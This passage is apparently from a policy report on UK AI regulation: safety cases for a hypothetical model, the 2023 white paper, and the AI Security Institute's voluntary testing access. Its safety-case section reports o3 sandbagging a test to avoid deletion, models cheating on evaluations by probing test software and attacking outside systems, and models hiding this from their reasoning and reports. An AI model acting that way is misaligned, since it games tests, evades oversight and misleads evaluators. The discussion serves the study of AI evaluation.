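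Fenwick can't let its testers attack a real power grid, so the template substitutes "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Suppose Fenwick runs a trial with 40 exercises. Non-experts with only a search engine solve 4, non-experts with Heron's help solve 9, and apprentice security workers solve 16. If the non-experts with Heron's help had also solved 16, Heron would have raised them to the level of an apprentice, and the claim would be false.

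Whether the figure of 9 is reassuring depends on how Fenwick chose the exercises and the participants. Fenwick has a commercial reason to pick exercises that Heron does badly, and volunteers may give up sooner than criminals would. Outside experts could check the choice of exercises, but nobody can easily recruit a realistic sample of attackers.

The result also depends on how hard Fenwick tried to get the best out of Heron. Attackers will experiment with prompts, connect the model to other software and, if they can, train it further. A hostile government might train it on a private collection of software flaws that Fenwick couldn't match. Fenwick could allow for this by lowering the number of solved exercises that counts as a failure from 16 to 12.

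Finally, Heron might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that existing models were very unlikely to be capable of this. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 test that makes this view look out of date. OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research gave OpenAI's model o3 a chemistry test along with a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

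The template treats each claim as simply true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could attach probabilities instead, which shows how quickly confidence drains away:

- Suppose Fenwick is 90% sure of each of five links: the list of scenarios, the exercises, the pass mark, its own efforts and Heron's.
- If the five are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.
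- To be 95% sure of the whole argument, Fenwick would have to be about 99% sure of every link.

If a link in the argument breaks, the argument no longer rules out a disaster, although one may not follow. Even so, the argument then falls far short of showing that the risk is as low as one in ten million.

AISI called the template a proof of concept and said it showed that people could write safety cases for current systems, but this was true only for a single danger. Goemans and colleagues did not think a case covering every danger over a model's whole life was feasible in 2024. AISI acknowledged that a full case would also have to cover matters such as staff training and the company's safety culture.

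### What happens when the model improves

An inability argument holds only while the model lacks the ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, compared with just over 10% of the time in early 2024. AISI's apprentice level may not be the same as the template's, so the figures don't prove that a particular safety case would fail. But a few improvements of that size would eliminate a margin like Fenwick's.

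Once the margin has gone, the company needs a different argument. It could claim that its safeguards stop people from getting dangerous help, that the model reliably behaves well even though it could do harm, or that other AI systems the company has reason to trust have checked the model. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had a well-established method of supporting any of these claims, and that users had found it easy to get around existing safeguards.

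Arguments that rely on safeguards or on a model's good behaviour are harder to make than inability arguments, because they are about what a model will do rather than the most it can do. A safeguard has to work against people trying to defeat it, and good behaviour has to continue in situations that no tester thought of. By the time a company needs these arguments, the model is also more dangerous. Inability arguments, the best-developed kind of AI safety case, therefore cover the models that least need a licence.

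Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think the researchers started from the wrong place. Safety cases in older industries cover a system from design to decommissioning. Much of the work on AI, they argue, consists of testing a finished model and calling it safe because the tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the test flights are only one part of the evidence. An AI developer could likewise change the training data so that a model learns little about chemical weapons, and explain that choice in the safety case.

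This is good advice, and Buhl and colleagues also recommend starting early, but it may help less with AI than with aircraft. An aircraft engineer can calculate what a thicker wing spar will do, but AI developers do not understand their models well enough to make that kind of prediction. They would still have to test the finished model to see whether the careful decision had worked.

### Whether the tests can be trusted

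In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat. AISI's cyber exercises ask a model to hack a simulated system within set rules. Some models searched the internet for the answer, attacked computers outside the exercise or probed the testing software for the solution. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and their cheating rates ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%. AISI treats these figures as minimums because its AI monitor may have missed some cheating. More capable models did not cheat more often.

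In one case, a setup error by AISI made an exercise impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing system. This set off a security alert. AISI reported no damage but said the attempt could have worked against a less secure system.

Asking the models what they had done was little help. They did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable evidence, since it often omitted the cheating. In some runs the reasoning included the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway.

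Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. In an inability argument this errs on the safe side, because Heron would seem more dangerous than it was. AISI reads the records of its published tests by hand and does not believe that any successful cheating has affected those results. CAISI, its American counterpart, did find that models had cheated successfully in coding and cyber tests. Cheating is a more serious problem for the arguments that have to replace inability, because a company would struggle to persuade an inspector that its model could be trusted to follow instructions if the model broke the rules in one test out of ten.

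A model that recognises a test causes the opposite problem, because it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model played a research assistant at an AI company and received tasks such as helping to make another model less inclined to preserve itself. A second AI model played its colleague and produced the computer's responses. The study tested whether any of the four models would secretly sabotage the work.

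The researchers found no sabotage. To make the test realistic, they copied the way a commercial coding assistant works and compared the results with records of AISI's own staff using it. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model could tell the test from the real records only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios. The researchers point out that a model might sabotage work only when it was confident of escaping notice, which their test could miss.

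If a model mentions less often that it may be in a test, that is also weak evidence that it has become worse at recognising tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned in writing, compared with 17.1% for an early version of the newer Claude Opus 4.5. But when the researchers asked directly, the newer model was slightly better at telling tests from real use. O'Brien reports that the pattern continued with Claude Opus 4.6, which AISI also tested. Opus 4.6 identified 80% of tests correctly, up from 72% for the model before it, but mentioned being in a test in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

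Tests can therefore still reveal a danger, but a test that finds none is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. An official judging a safety case would need to know how the developer had ruled out both cheating and good behaviour put on for the test.

### Criticism from older industries

Safety cases had critics long before anyone applied them to AI. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE had left about 40% of the hazards it identified unresolved. The people responsible assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so they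 treated it as paperwork. The safety case missed the danger of fuel leaking onto a hot pipe, which probably caused the fire.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, which she considers a deeper problem than careless work. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Her argument applies fairly strongly to Fenwick, which chose the exercises, the pass mark and the volunteers, and which earns nothing until Heron goes on sale.

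Defenders reply that bad safety cases are a reason to write better ones. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely approve decisions already taken, and say that real risk management from the start of a project prevents it. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep the method, but he recommended shorter documents, written with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and suggested calling them "risk cases".

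The AI researchers have tried to build some opposition into the safety case. The template lists the ways each claim could fail. AISI wants teams of attackers to try to break a company's safeguards. Buhl and colleagues suggest an outside group could write a rival document, which they too call a risk case, arguing that the model is dangerous. However, Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Such an opponent would answer much of Leveson's objection if they were skilled and gained nothing from the model's release.

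The accident record does little to settle the argument. Excluding helicopter crashes, two accidents on British offshore installations killed ten or more people before the safety case rules took effect in 1993: the Sea Gem in 1965 and Piper Alpha in 1988. No accident has done so since. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if the risk had never changed, two accidents falling at random between 1965 and 2026 would have had about a one in five chance, (28 ÷ 61)², of both coming before 1993. Companies also bought better equipment after Piper Alpha, some of which they might have bought without the safety case rules. And American airlines achieved an excellent safety record largely under detailed rules, without safety cases of the British kind.

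Nobody can show from accident figures that a safety case law would make AI safer, but Parliament legislated without such proof in 1992 and 2022.

### Who in Britain could judge a case

Buhl and colleagues draw one firm lesson from other industries, including from the Nimrod aircraft, which is that safety cases fail without a capable reviewer. In Britain, the skills such a reviewer needs are split between different organisations.

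AISI knows the most about the models. Its staff can repeat a developer's tests, notice when a model has cheated and judge whether the developer tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. But AISI is not a regulator, and it had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. HSE's offshore division had 226 staff a year after it began.

AISI also tests models by agreement with the companies, which limits what it sees. Souly and colleagues could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, and AISI's study of cheating lacked the same access for two later OpenAI models. A regulator with legal powers could require companies to provide this reasoning.

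HSE and ONR have the opposite strengths. Their inspectors know how to question a safety case, examine a company's management and refuse permission to a powerful business, but they would need help with almost everything specific to an AI model. The government could assemble a joint team, but long queues followed when the Building Safety Regulator borrowed specialists for each application. A permanent team would be safer, though Buhl and colleagues expect it would have to pay more than the usual government salary to attract people from AI companies.

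If AISI judged safety cases, it would also have a conflict of interest, because it helped to write the template for them. A developer that had followed AISI's method could reasonably expect AISI to approve the result. Ritchie and colleagues propose keeping AISI as an expert adviser to a separate regulator, which would reduce this conflict.

The number of cases looks manageable, since only a few companies build frontier models and HSE had to deal with more than 200 offshore installations. Time would be tighter, because an offshore operator submits its case six months before production starts, and an AI company may want to release another model within that time. AISI already warns that pressure to move quickly could leave outside testers too little time to check their results.

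### The objection that the science is too young

The best argument against requiring AI safety cases by law is that nobody yet knows how to write a good one. Buhl and colleagues, who favour the method, say that decision-makers should not rely on early safety cases, and that regulators may want to wait until they can tell companies what they expect. A law that came too soon might lead the government to approve a series of safety cases as flawed as the one for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft.

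Britain began licensing nuclear reactors before the science of assessing their safety was mature. Parliament required licences for reactors in 1959. F. R. Farmer of the Atomic Energy Authority proposed a systematic way to weigh the likelihood of each reactor accident against its size in 1967, and nuclear inspectors did not publish their principles for assessing power reactors until 1979. The offshore regulations also came while companies were still arguing about how far to trust numerical estimates of risk. In both industries, the law gave companies a reason to improve their methods and gave inspectors practice in judging them.

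The comparison is limited because early reactor designers, though they had much to learn, could measure temperatures and count valve failures. A reactor did not run differently because an inspector was present, as an AI model might. AI developers also have less to build on than the offshore industry had in 1992. The history shows that Parliament can license an industry before its safety methods are mature, but it is weaker evidence that the methods for AI would mature as quickly.

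Buhl and colleagues reply more directly that if nobody can make a convincing case that a very capable model is safe, the company should not release it. On this view, weak science is no reason to do without licensing, because the regulator should refuse a licence when the science cannot support a safety case. That follows from the burden of proof in any safety case, but it would turn a licensing law into a ban on some of the most valuable products in the world for as long as the research took. Even if the logic is sound, ministers who wanted those products in Britain would have good reason to avoid such a law.

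They could have chosen something in between. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could start by receiving safety cases and commenting on them, then gain the power to block releases once it had practice and if the evidence of serious risk grew stronger. A duty to submit a safety case would not have required certainty that the case was right. The science was immature, which is a fair reason for not having a full licensing law in 2024, but it does not explain why Britain still had no duty to submit a case by the end of 2026.

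## The 2023 white paper and the choice to rely on existing regulators

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government decided against an AI law in March 2023, before AISI existed and more than a year before British researchers sketched a safety case for a frontier model. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the decision in a white paper (a formal statement of government policy), *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). The government wanted existing regulators to deal with AI in the industries they already supervised. That gave HSE and ONR a clear role in factories and power stations, but it put nobody in charge of the companies that build general-purpose models.

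### What ministers decided

DSIT gave regulators five principles, which had no legal force. AI should be safe, secure and robust; suitably transparent and explainable; and fair. Somebody should be accountable for it, and people it harms should be able to challenge its decisions. Regulators would apply the principles with their existing powers, and DSIT did not plan to widen any regulator's remit.

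DSIT expected to add one law later, "when parliamentary time allows", giving regulators a duty to pay "due regard" to the principles. Each regulator could still decide that a particular principle called for no action in its industry, and DSIT would drop the duty if regulators managed well without it. The duty would have bound regulators, not AI companies, so Parliament could have passed everything DSIT planned without requiring any developer to write a safety case or apply for a licence.

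Rules would depend on what people used AI for. In DSIT's example, a chatbot that answers questions for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps diagnose patients. This approach is sensible for most AI and is roughly how HSE and ONR treat other technology, but it works badly for a general-purpose model, which has no fixed list of uses.

In a case study on large language models, the type of AI behind modern chatbots, DSIT accepted that they were hard to govern because no single regulator was likely to have them within its remit. But it thought specific action would be "premature". It mentioned that a law could require companies to report models above a certain size, but did not propose one.

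### The reasons ministers gave

DSIT worried mainly that rigid legal duties could hold back AI companies and leave the government less able to respond as the technology changed. It thought a new regulator for all AI would cause confusion and would probably interfere with existing regulators. Michelle Donelan, the Science Secretary, added that Britain was free to choose its own approach now that it had left the European Union. She hoped this approach would attract AI companies from abroad.

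The government also had advice from Sir Patrick Vallance, its outgoing chief scientific adviser, who had reviewed the regulation of new technologies. He warned that regulating AI too early could stifle innovation, but also that the government had only a short time to provide clear rules if it wanted Britain to be a top place to build AI companies. Computer Weekly reports that he advocated a "light touch" and that ministers accepted all his recommendations in mid-March, about two weeks before they published the white paper.

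Industry strongly supported starting without a statute. Some businesses and regulators wanted more, and some regulators worried that they lacked a legal basis for applying the principles.

The government knew little about AI, which was a good reason for caution, though ministers did not stress it. DSIT had about 20 people working on AI in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model available to the public. A team that small could hardly have designed a licensing scheme, let alone run one. DSIT planned a central team to look for risks that fell between regulators' remits, including unlikely but extreme ones such as a threat to human existence. The central team could suggest changes to a regulator's remit but would have no power over companies.

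DSIT was open to AI legislation in some cases. It accepted that regulators alone could not deal with self-driving cars, which existing law kept off the road, and Parliament later passed the Automated Vehicles Act.

### What HSE and ONR regulate

HSE says it regulates AI that affects health and safety in the workplaces it supervises, and AI in machinery and other equipment for use at work. If a warehouse buys self-steering forklift trucks, the employer must assess the risks, including cyberattacks, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE does not need a new law for this, because the 1974 Act sets goals that apply whatever the technology.

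HSE works on the principle that whoever creates a risk is best placed to control it. For a frontier model, that would be the developer. A court could conceivably apply the 1974 Act's duty to protect people who are not employees to a London company whose model helped someone make a poison. HSE has not claimed a role in such cases. Its published plans for 2026/27 include new guidance on AI at work and research into how relying on AI affects staff at hazardous sites, but nothing on the developers of general-purpose models.

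The Office for Nuclear Regulation's AI policy (ONR, 2024) also holds AI to the same regulatory principles as any other technology, and requires nuclear operators to justify using it. The more safety depends on an AI system, the more fully the operator must explain how it works. At that time, no civil nuclear operator was using AI for a critical safety or security function.

ONR had already seen outlines of such a justification in a regulatory sandbox it ran with the Environment Agency. In a sandbox, regulators and companies work through a new technology together before anyone relies on it. For this one, a panel of experts wrote outline safety cases for two possible uses of AI in the nuclear industry. The two regulators found little established good practice to judge them by, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. ONR (2026) reported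 on a second exercise, which lasted seven months and covered AI that sorts data and AI that interprets images.

### An AI tool in a nuclear power station

Suppose a nuclear power station wants to use Heron, a frontier model sold by the invented company Fenwick, to search photographs of pipework for cracks. An engineering firm builds a tool for this and connects it to Heron.

The tool changes how the plant checks its pipes, so the company that holds the site licence must consider what could happen if the tool went wrong. If human inspectors still examine every photograph, ONR's demands are modest. The licensee has to show that the plant would stay safe if Heron failed, which includes showing that the inspectors won't grow careless about photographs Heron has already passed. If the licensee wants to rely on Heron alone, ONR would expect a much fuller explanation of how the model reaches its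 answers. Fenwick itself might be unable to give one, and the licensee would probably have to keep a separate check that doesn't use AI.

The engineering firm and Fenwick can do some of this work, but the licensee remains legally accountable. If Fenwick replaced Heron with a new version overnight, the licensee would have to assess the change as it would a new pump, so the licensee would be wise to insist on a fixed version. ONR can examine how the licensee manages its suppliers, and it can stop the plant from using the tool.

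None of this settles whether Fenwick should have released Heron in the first place. The plant's safety case covers the danger that Heron misses a crack. It does not need to cover the danger that Heron competently helps a stranger with a biological weapon. If ONR rejected the tool, Fenwick would lose one customer but could still sell Heron to everyone else.

A hospital that used Heron to read X-rays would answer to other regulators, who would examine that particular use. Some regulators could act against Fenwick directly, for instance under data protection law if it misused personal information in training. But no regulator was responsible for deciding whether Heron was safe enough to release.

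ONR had shown little interest in taking on more responsibility. In its reply to the white paper, it opposed the proposed duty to have regard to the principles because its existing duties already gave it a strong mandate to regulate AI (ONR, 2023). It answered only the questions related to its own experience and skipped those on foundation models, DSIT's term for general models such as Heron. This was reasonable for a nuclear regulator, but if every regulator answered only from its own experience, none would ask for power over Fenwick.

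### The February 2024 response

DSIT published its reply to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), in February, after the government had hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and founded AISI. Ministers kept the five principles but still declined to give them legal force. They offered regulators £10 million to build up their knowledge of AI and asked some of them to publish their plans by the end of April. ONR responded with its policy on AI.

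The bigger change was in DSIT's view of developers. In 2023 it worried that giving them too much responsibility would hamper innovation. Eleven months later it acknowledged that the developers of the most capable general-purpose models had the least clear legal responsibilities, although their products posed some of the greatest potential risks. The businesses that used a model might be badly placed to spot its dangers. DSIT also conceded that commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and it expected every country to want binding rules eventually.

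The rules that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had in mind would apply to a small number of companies. Officials would identify them by how much computing power they used in training and how well their models did in tests, and would adjust the thresholds as AI advanced. Companies might have to disclose what data they had used, manage risks in a set way or change how they were run. DSIT saw growing agreement that governments should explore testing and risk assessment before release. It also asked whether dangerous abilities should trigger controls on publishing a model's weights, and when it might be necessary to pause development, but it did not propose a licence.

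Ministers would consider legislating only if:

1. existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and they had found targeted measures that would reduce the risks;
2. they were not confident that every relevant company would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
3. existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
4. they were confident that binding rules would reduce the risks significantly without unduly harming innovation or competition.

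Each condition is reasonable by itself, since a minister should not pass a law that is unnecessary or useless. DSIT's own account of the gaps in the law came close to satisfying the third. The second was harder to meet, because ministers would probably keep trusting the companies until one visibly broke a promise or refused to make one. The fourth required ministers to be confident about the effects of a kind of law nobody in Britain had tried.

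Together, the conditions reversed the burden of proof in a safety case. A developer could release its model unless the government first concluded that the safeguards were inadequate and that a law would help. DSIT left ministers to judge whether the conditions had been met and set no date for doing so.

The law firm Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation* says that DSIT was expected to report by the end of 2024 on its work on new duties for developers. Sunak's government lost power that July.

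### Two parliamentary committees

Parliament's committees disagreed about how worried to be about AI. Four days before DSIT's response, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The committee complained that the government had focused too much on a narrow idea of AI safety, and wanted more attention to economic opportunities and to present problems such as breaches of copyright. It thought that fears for human survival were exaggerated, and that a disaster killing thousands of people in Britain was unlikely within three years. It also feared that the largest AI companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

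The more sceptical committee opposed a sweeping law on language models at that stage, but it still wanted something stronger than the government's policy. It wanted compulsory safety tests for high-risk models because it thought relying on promises from a few firms was naive.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was keener on legislation. In August 2023 it urged ministers to include a short AI bill in that autumn's King's Speech, which lists the government's planned bills for the coming session of Parliament, but they did not. In *Governance of artificial intelligence* (2024), published in May during the election campaign, the committee advised the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators and voluntary promises proved inadequate. It also wanted ministers to report to Parliament every three months on whether their conditions for a law had been met,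 which would have made the issue harder to neglect. It called the £10 million for regulators clearly insufficient.

### How far the choice set the later course

The white paper created no law, so later governments could abandon its approach without repealing anything. Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the most powerful models.

The choice to rely on existing regulators left Labour, unlike ministers after Piper Alpha, with no suitable Act to extend and no regulator experienced in supervising the companies concerned. DSIT had said that AISI was "not a regulator" and would not declare any system safe. Anyone drafting a bill would have to choose or create a regulator as well as write the rules, which made the bill larger and gave departments and companies more to argue about.

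The government also continued to rely routinely on existing regulators to deal with AI. In a joint letter, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, Labour's science and business secretaries, Kendall and Kyle, asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on their progress every year. These plans may well improve how hospitals and banks use AI, but they give no regulator power over the release of a frontier model.

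The 2023 decision to rely on existing regulators is a good explanation for Britain's late start, but a much weaker one for why it still had no law at the end of 2026. By February 2024 the government had accepted that those regulators did not properly cover frontier developers, so later ministers could not justify delaying a law by saying that nobody had noticed the gap.

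## Testing by agreement at the AI Safety Institute and its 2025 renaming

From November 2023, Britain had a public body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), that tested frontier models, sometimes before their release. No law required companies to provide their models, so AISI relied on whatever access developers agreed to give it. Ministers often cited its work when MPs and peers asked about regulating AI, which suggests that the tests may have taken the place of a law.

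### The promises made at Bletchley and Seoul

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the British government early or priority access to their models for safety research. A small taskforce led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, was to do the research. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and asked more companies to take part.

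In his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) complained that until then only the companies had tested their new models for safety. He announced a "landmark agreement" to test models before release, and welcomed the companies' willingness to deepen Britain's "privileged access". In a press release, the UK government described a move away from leaving it to companies alone to decide whether their models were safe.

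In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies recognised the importance of working together on tests. They called it critical to assess the risks of new models both before and after release, and expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice. But the agreement did not oblige any company to give AISI a model, set a date for doing so or specify what would happen if AISI found a danger.

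The text also gave governments a role in ensuring that outsiders tested models "developed within their countries", which for most frontier models meant the US government. A government whose citizens used a model was still responsible for protecting them, but gained no claim to see the model first. This mattered three years later, when American officials wanted to test models themselves before Britain did.

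Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit, in Seoul, in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, among them Amazon, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained further signatories by February 2025. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper from a think tank founded by the former Prime Minister, summarises the main promises. Each company would:

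- assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their lives;
- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable;
- explain how it would keep risks within those thresholds;
- decide in advance what to do if a model exceeded them.

The Seoul commitments were more specific than the Bletchley statement about what companies should do themselves, but they did little to settle who else could check. A company could keep all four promises without giving AISI access to an unreleased model.

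### What AISI's testers receive

Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the government in February 2025, followed by OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. Such a memorandum records what two sides intend to do and normally creates no legal duty.

The government's agreements with AI companies covered more than safety testing. The Anthropic agreement, which ministers announced in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, was mostly about using AI in public services, science and the wider economy. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, added that the company would keep working with AISI to evaluate its models. OpenAI's memorandum covered public services and infrastructure as well as sharing technical information with AISI. Google DeepMind's agreement with AISI focused on joint research, for example into monitoring a model's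 written reasoning. Ministers were asking the same companies for safety tests and for help with economic growth, so they had a reason to avoid a quarrel if a company provided a model for testing late or not at all.

Suppose a company called Fenwick plans to put its model Heron on sale on 1 June. In early May it might give AISI's testers remote access to a nearly finished version running on Fenwick's own computers, so the testers would never hold the weights. They would set Heron hacking exercises, ask it about dangerous pathogens and try to get around its filters. Fenwick may also supply a version with the filters switched off, so they can see the most Heron could do. It may or may not let them read Heron's written reasoning.

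In late May the testers report to Fenwick, which fixes a filter they have broken. If they still think Heron is too dangerous, they can tell Fenwick and warn ministers, but the release remains Fenwick's decision. Fenwick can also keep changing Heron until the release, so the version on sale may differ from the one AISI tested. Fenwick could have refused to take part without breaking any law.

Deeper access would allow better tests. The Tony Blair Institute accepts that some evaluations may require access to a model's weights or training data, but warns that other governments might then demand the same access and put trade secrets at risk. A company with customers in fifty countries could reasonably worry about this.

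### An AISI tester and a safety inspector

An inspector's powers come mainly from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 for HSE and the Energy Act 2013 for ONR.

| | HSE or ONR | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Can enter a workplace at any reasonable time | Sees a model if the developer agrees |
| Documents | Can demand those an investigation needs | Can ask for them |
| Questions | Can require answers, and a signed declaration that they are true | Relies on staff being willing to talk |
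| Testing | Can take samples, and dismantle or test dangerous equipment | Tests the version the developer supplies |
| Faults | Can order a company to correct a breach by a set date | Can recommend a correction |
| Immediate danger | Can prohibit an activity that risks serious injury | Can warn the developer and ministers |
| Permission | HSE must accept an offshore safety case; ONR licenses nuclear sites | None; the developer decides on release |
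| Refusal to cooperate | A criminal offence | No penalty |

An inspector's powers have limits. Answers that an inspector compels from a person cannot be used as evidence against that person, and a company can appeal to an employment tribunal against an order to stop work. But the order normally stays in force during the appeal, whereas a developer that disagrees with AISI can put its model on sale before arguing its case, and does not have to argue it at all.

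Council inspectors enforce the 1974 Act in most offices, so one of them could enter Google DeepMind's London headquarters and demand to examine a faulty heater that posed a fire risk. A tester from AISI could not insist on seeing an unreleased model in the same building.

In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* reports his speech and quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who replied that it contained "no obligation on AI developers". HSE can make much the same request of an offshore operator in a notice, and an operator that ignores the notice risks prosecution.

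### The dispute of 2024

Voluntary access started badly. In late April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to early testing had not yet provided access. When Computer Weekly asked DSIT for its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* whether voluntary promises were enough, the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". Those agreements mostly covered how companies would manage risks, so the reply did not explain why AISI was still waiting for the models.

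AISI published its first test results, covering five models, in May. Simple tricks got around the safeguards of every model, and several models answered chemistry and biology questions at the level of someone with a doctorate. Developers could use such results to improve their next models, but Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* explains that all five tested models were already available to the public.

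The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also found that month that AISI had been unable to get some models for early testing. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee considered this a breach of the Bletchley agreement. It wanted the next government to name the developers that refused and publish their reasons. Naming them might have persuaded companies that cared about their reputations to cooperate. But the Bletchley text was so loosely worded that a company could fairly reply that it had never promised to hand over a particular model.

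Only three months earlier, DSIT had said it would consider a law if it was not confident that companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. The delays should have weakened its confidence. Because the agreement set no deadline, ministers could more easily describe companies as slow to cooperate when others might have said they had failed to cooperate.

Access improved later in 2024. AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October, and OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. They published their reports on both models after release, so outsiders could not use them to argue for a delay.

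### The renaming of February 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Science Secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The new name was meant to reflect its work on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that other parts of his department dealt with bias, through a competition for ways to make AI fairer and work on AI assurance (checking that AI systems do what their suppliers claim). The institute gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, whose tasks included finding ways to stop abusers using AI to make images of children. The institute would also work more closely with defence scientists and the intelligence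 agencies' cyber security experts.

Most of the research continued. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and Kyle said in Munich that the institute's work "won't change". He kept the risk of people losing control of AI on its list of concerns, and told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their weights were public.

Kyle's claim of continuity is mostly convincing. He told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025) that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". AISI's first published tests had covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, models acting on their own, and the strength of safeguards, but not bias. In November 2023, Matt Clifford, who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit for Sunak, had already told Parliament in evidence that AI safety was partly a matter of national security. However, the Bletchley statement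 had also included "societal risks" among the things that governments and companies would test for, and the new remit left less room for those.

Critics paid more attention to the timing. The AI Action Summit in Paris had ended three days before the announcement, and Britain and the United States had declined to sign its joint declaration. US Vice-President JD Vance had told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* treated Britain's refusal and the renaming as a hint that the government would seek growth without being held back by regulation. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* described a retreat from prevention.

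The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected instead to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's scientists, because frontier models have security flaws of their own, which the armed forces would be taking on.

Ministers probably did want to please Washington, or at least to avoid a word that had become unwelcome there. The American institute dropped "safety" from its own name four months later. But the renaming is weak evidence about why Britain had no licensing law, because AISI had no power over developers under either name. It is better evidence of the government's priorities. The Tony Blair Institute had suggested early 2025, around the Paris summit, as an ideal time to introduce an AI bill. Instead, ministers renamed the institute in the week of the summit and announced the agreement with Anthropic the same day.

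### How access worked in 2026

By the spring of 2026, testing by agreement was producing useful warnings. AISI tested Mythos, a new Anthropic model, and found it substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had assessed before. Ministers reported this finding in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, along with AISI's estimate that the abilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, down from every eight.

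Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of debates, reports that in June a minister told peers that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations to see both Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*, Narayan told Reuters in August that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

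His claim is plausible but hard to check, since outsiders would need to know which models AISI had requested but not received. It also leaves out Chinese developers. If one of them published a model's weights, AISI could test the model thoroughly, but so could anyone else.

The claim was out of date within weeks. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says the company had never before left the institute out of its early testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. There had been a warning in June, when the American government restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* reports that the government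 relaxed the rules on Mythos 5 for some trusted partners two weeks later.

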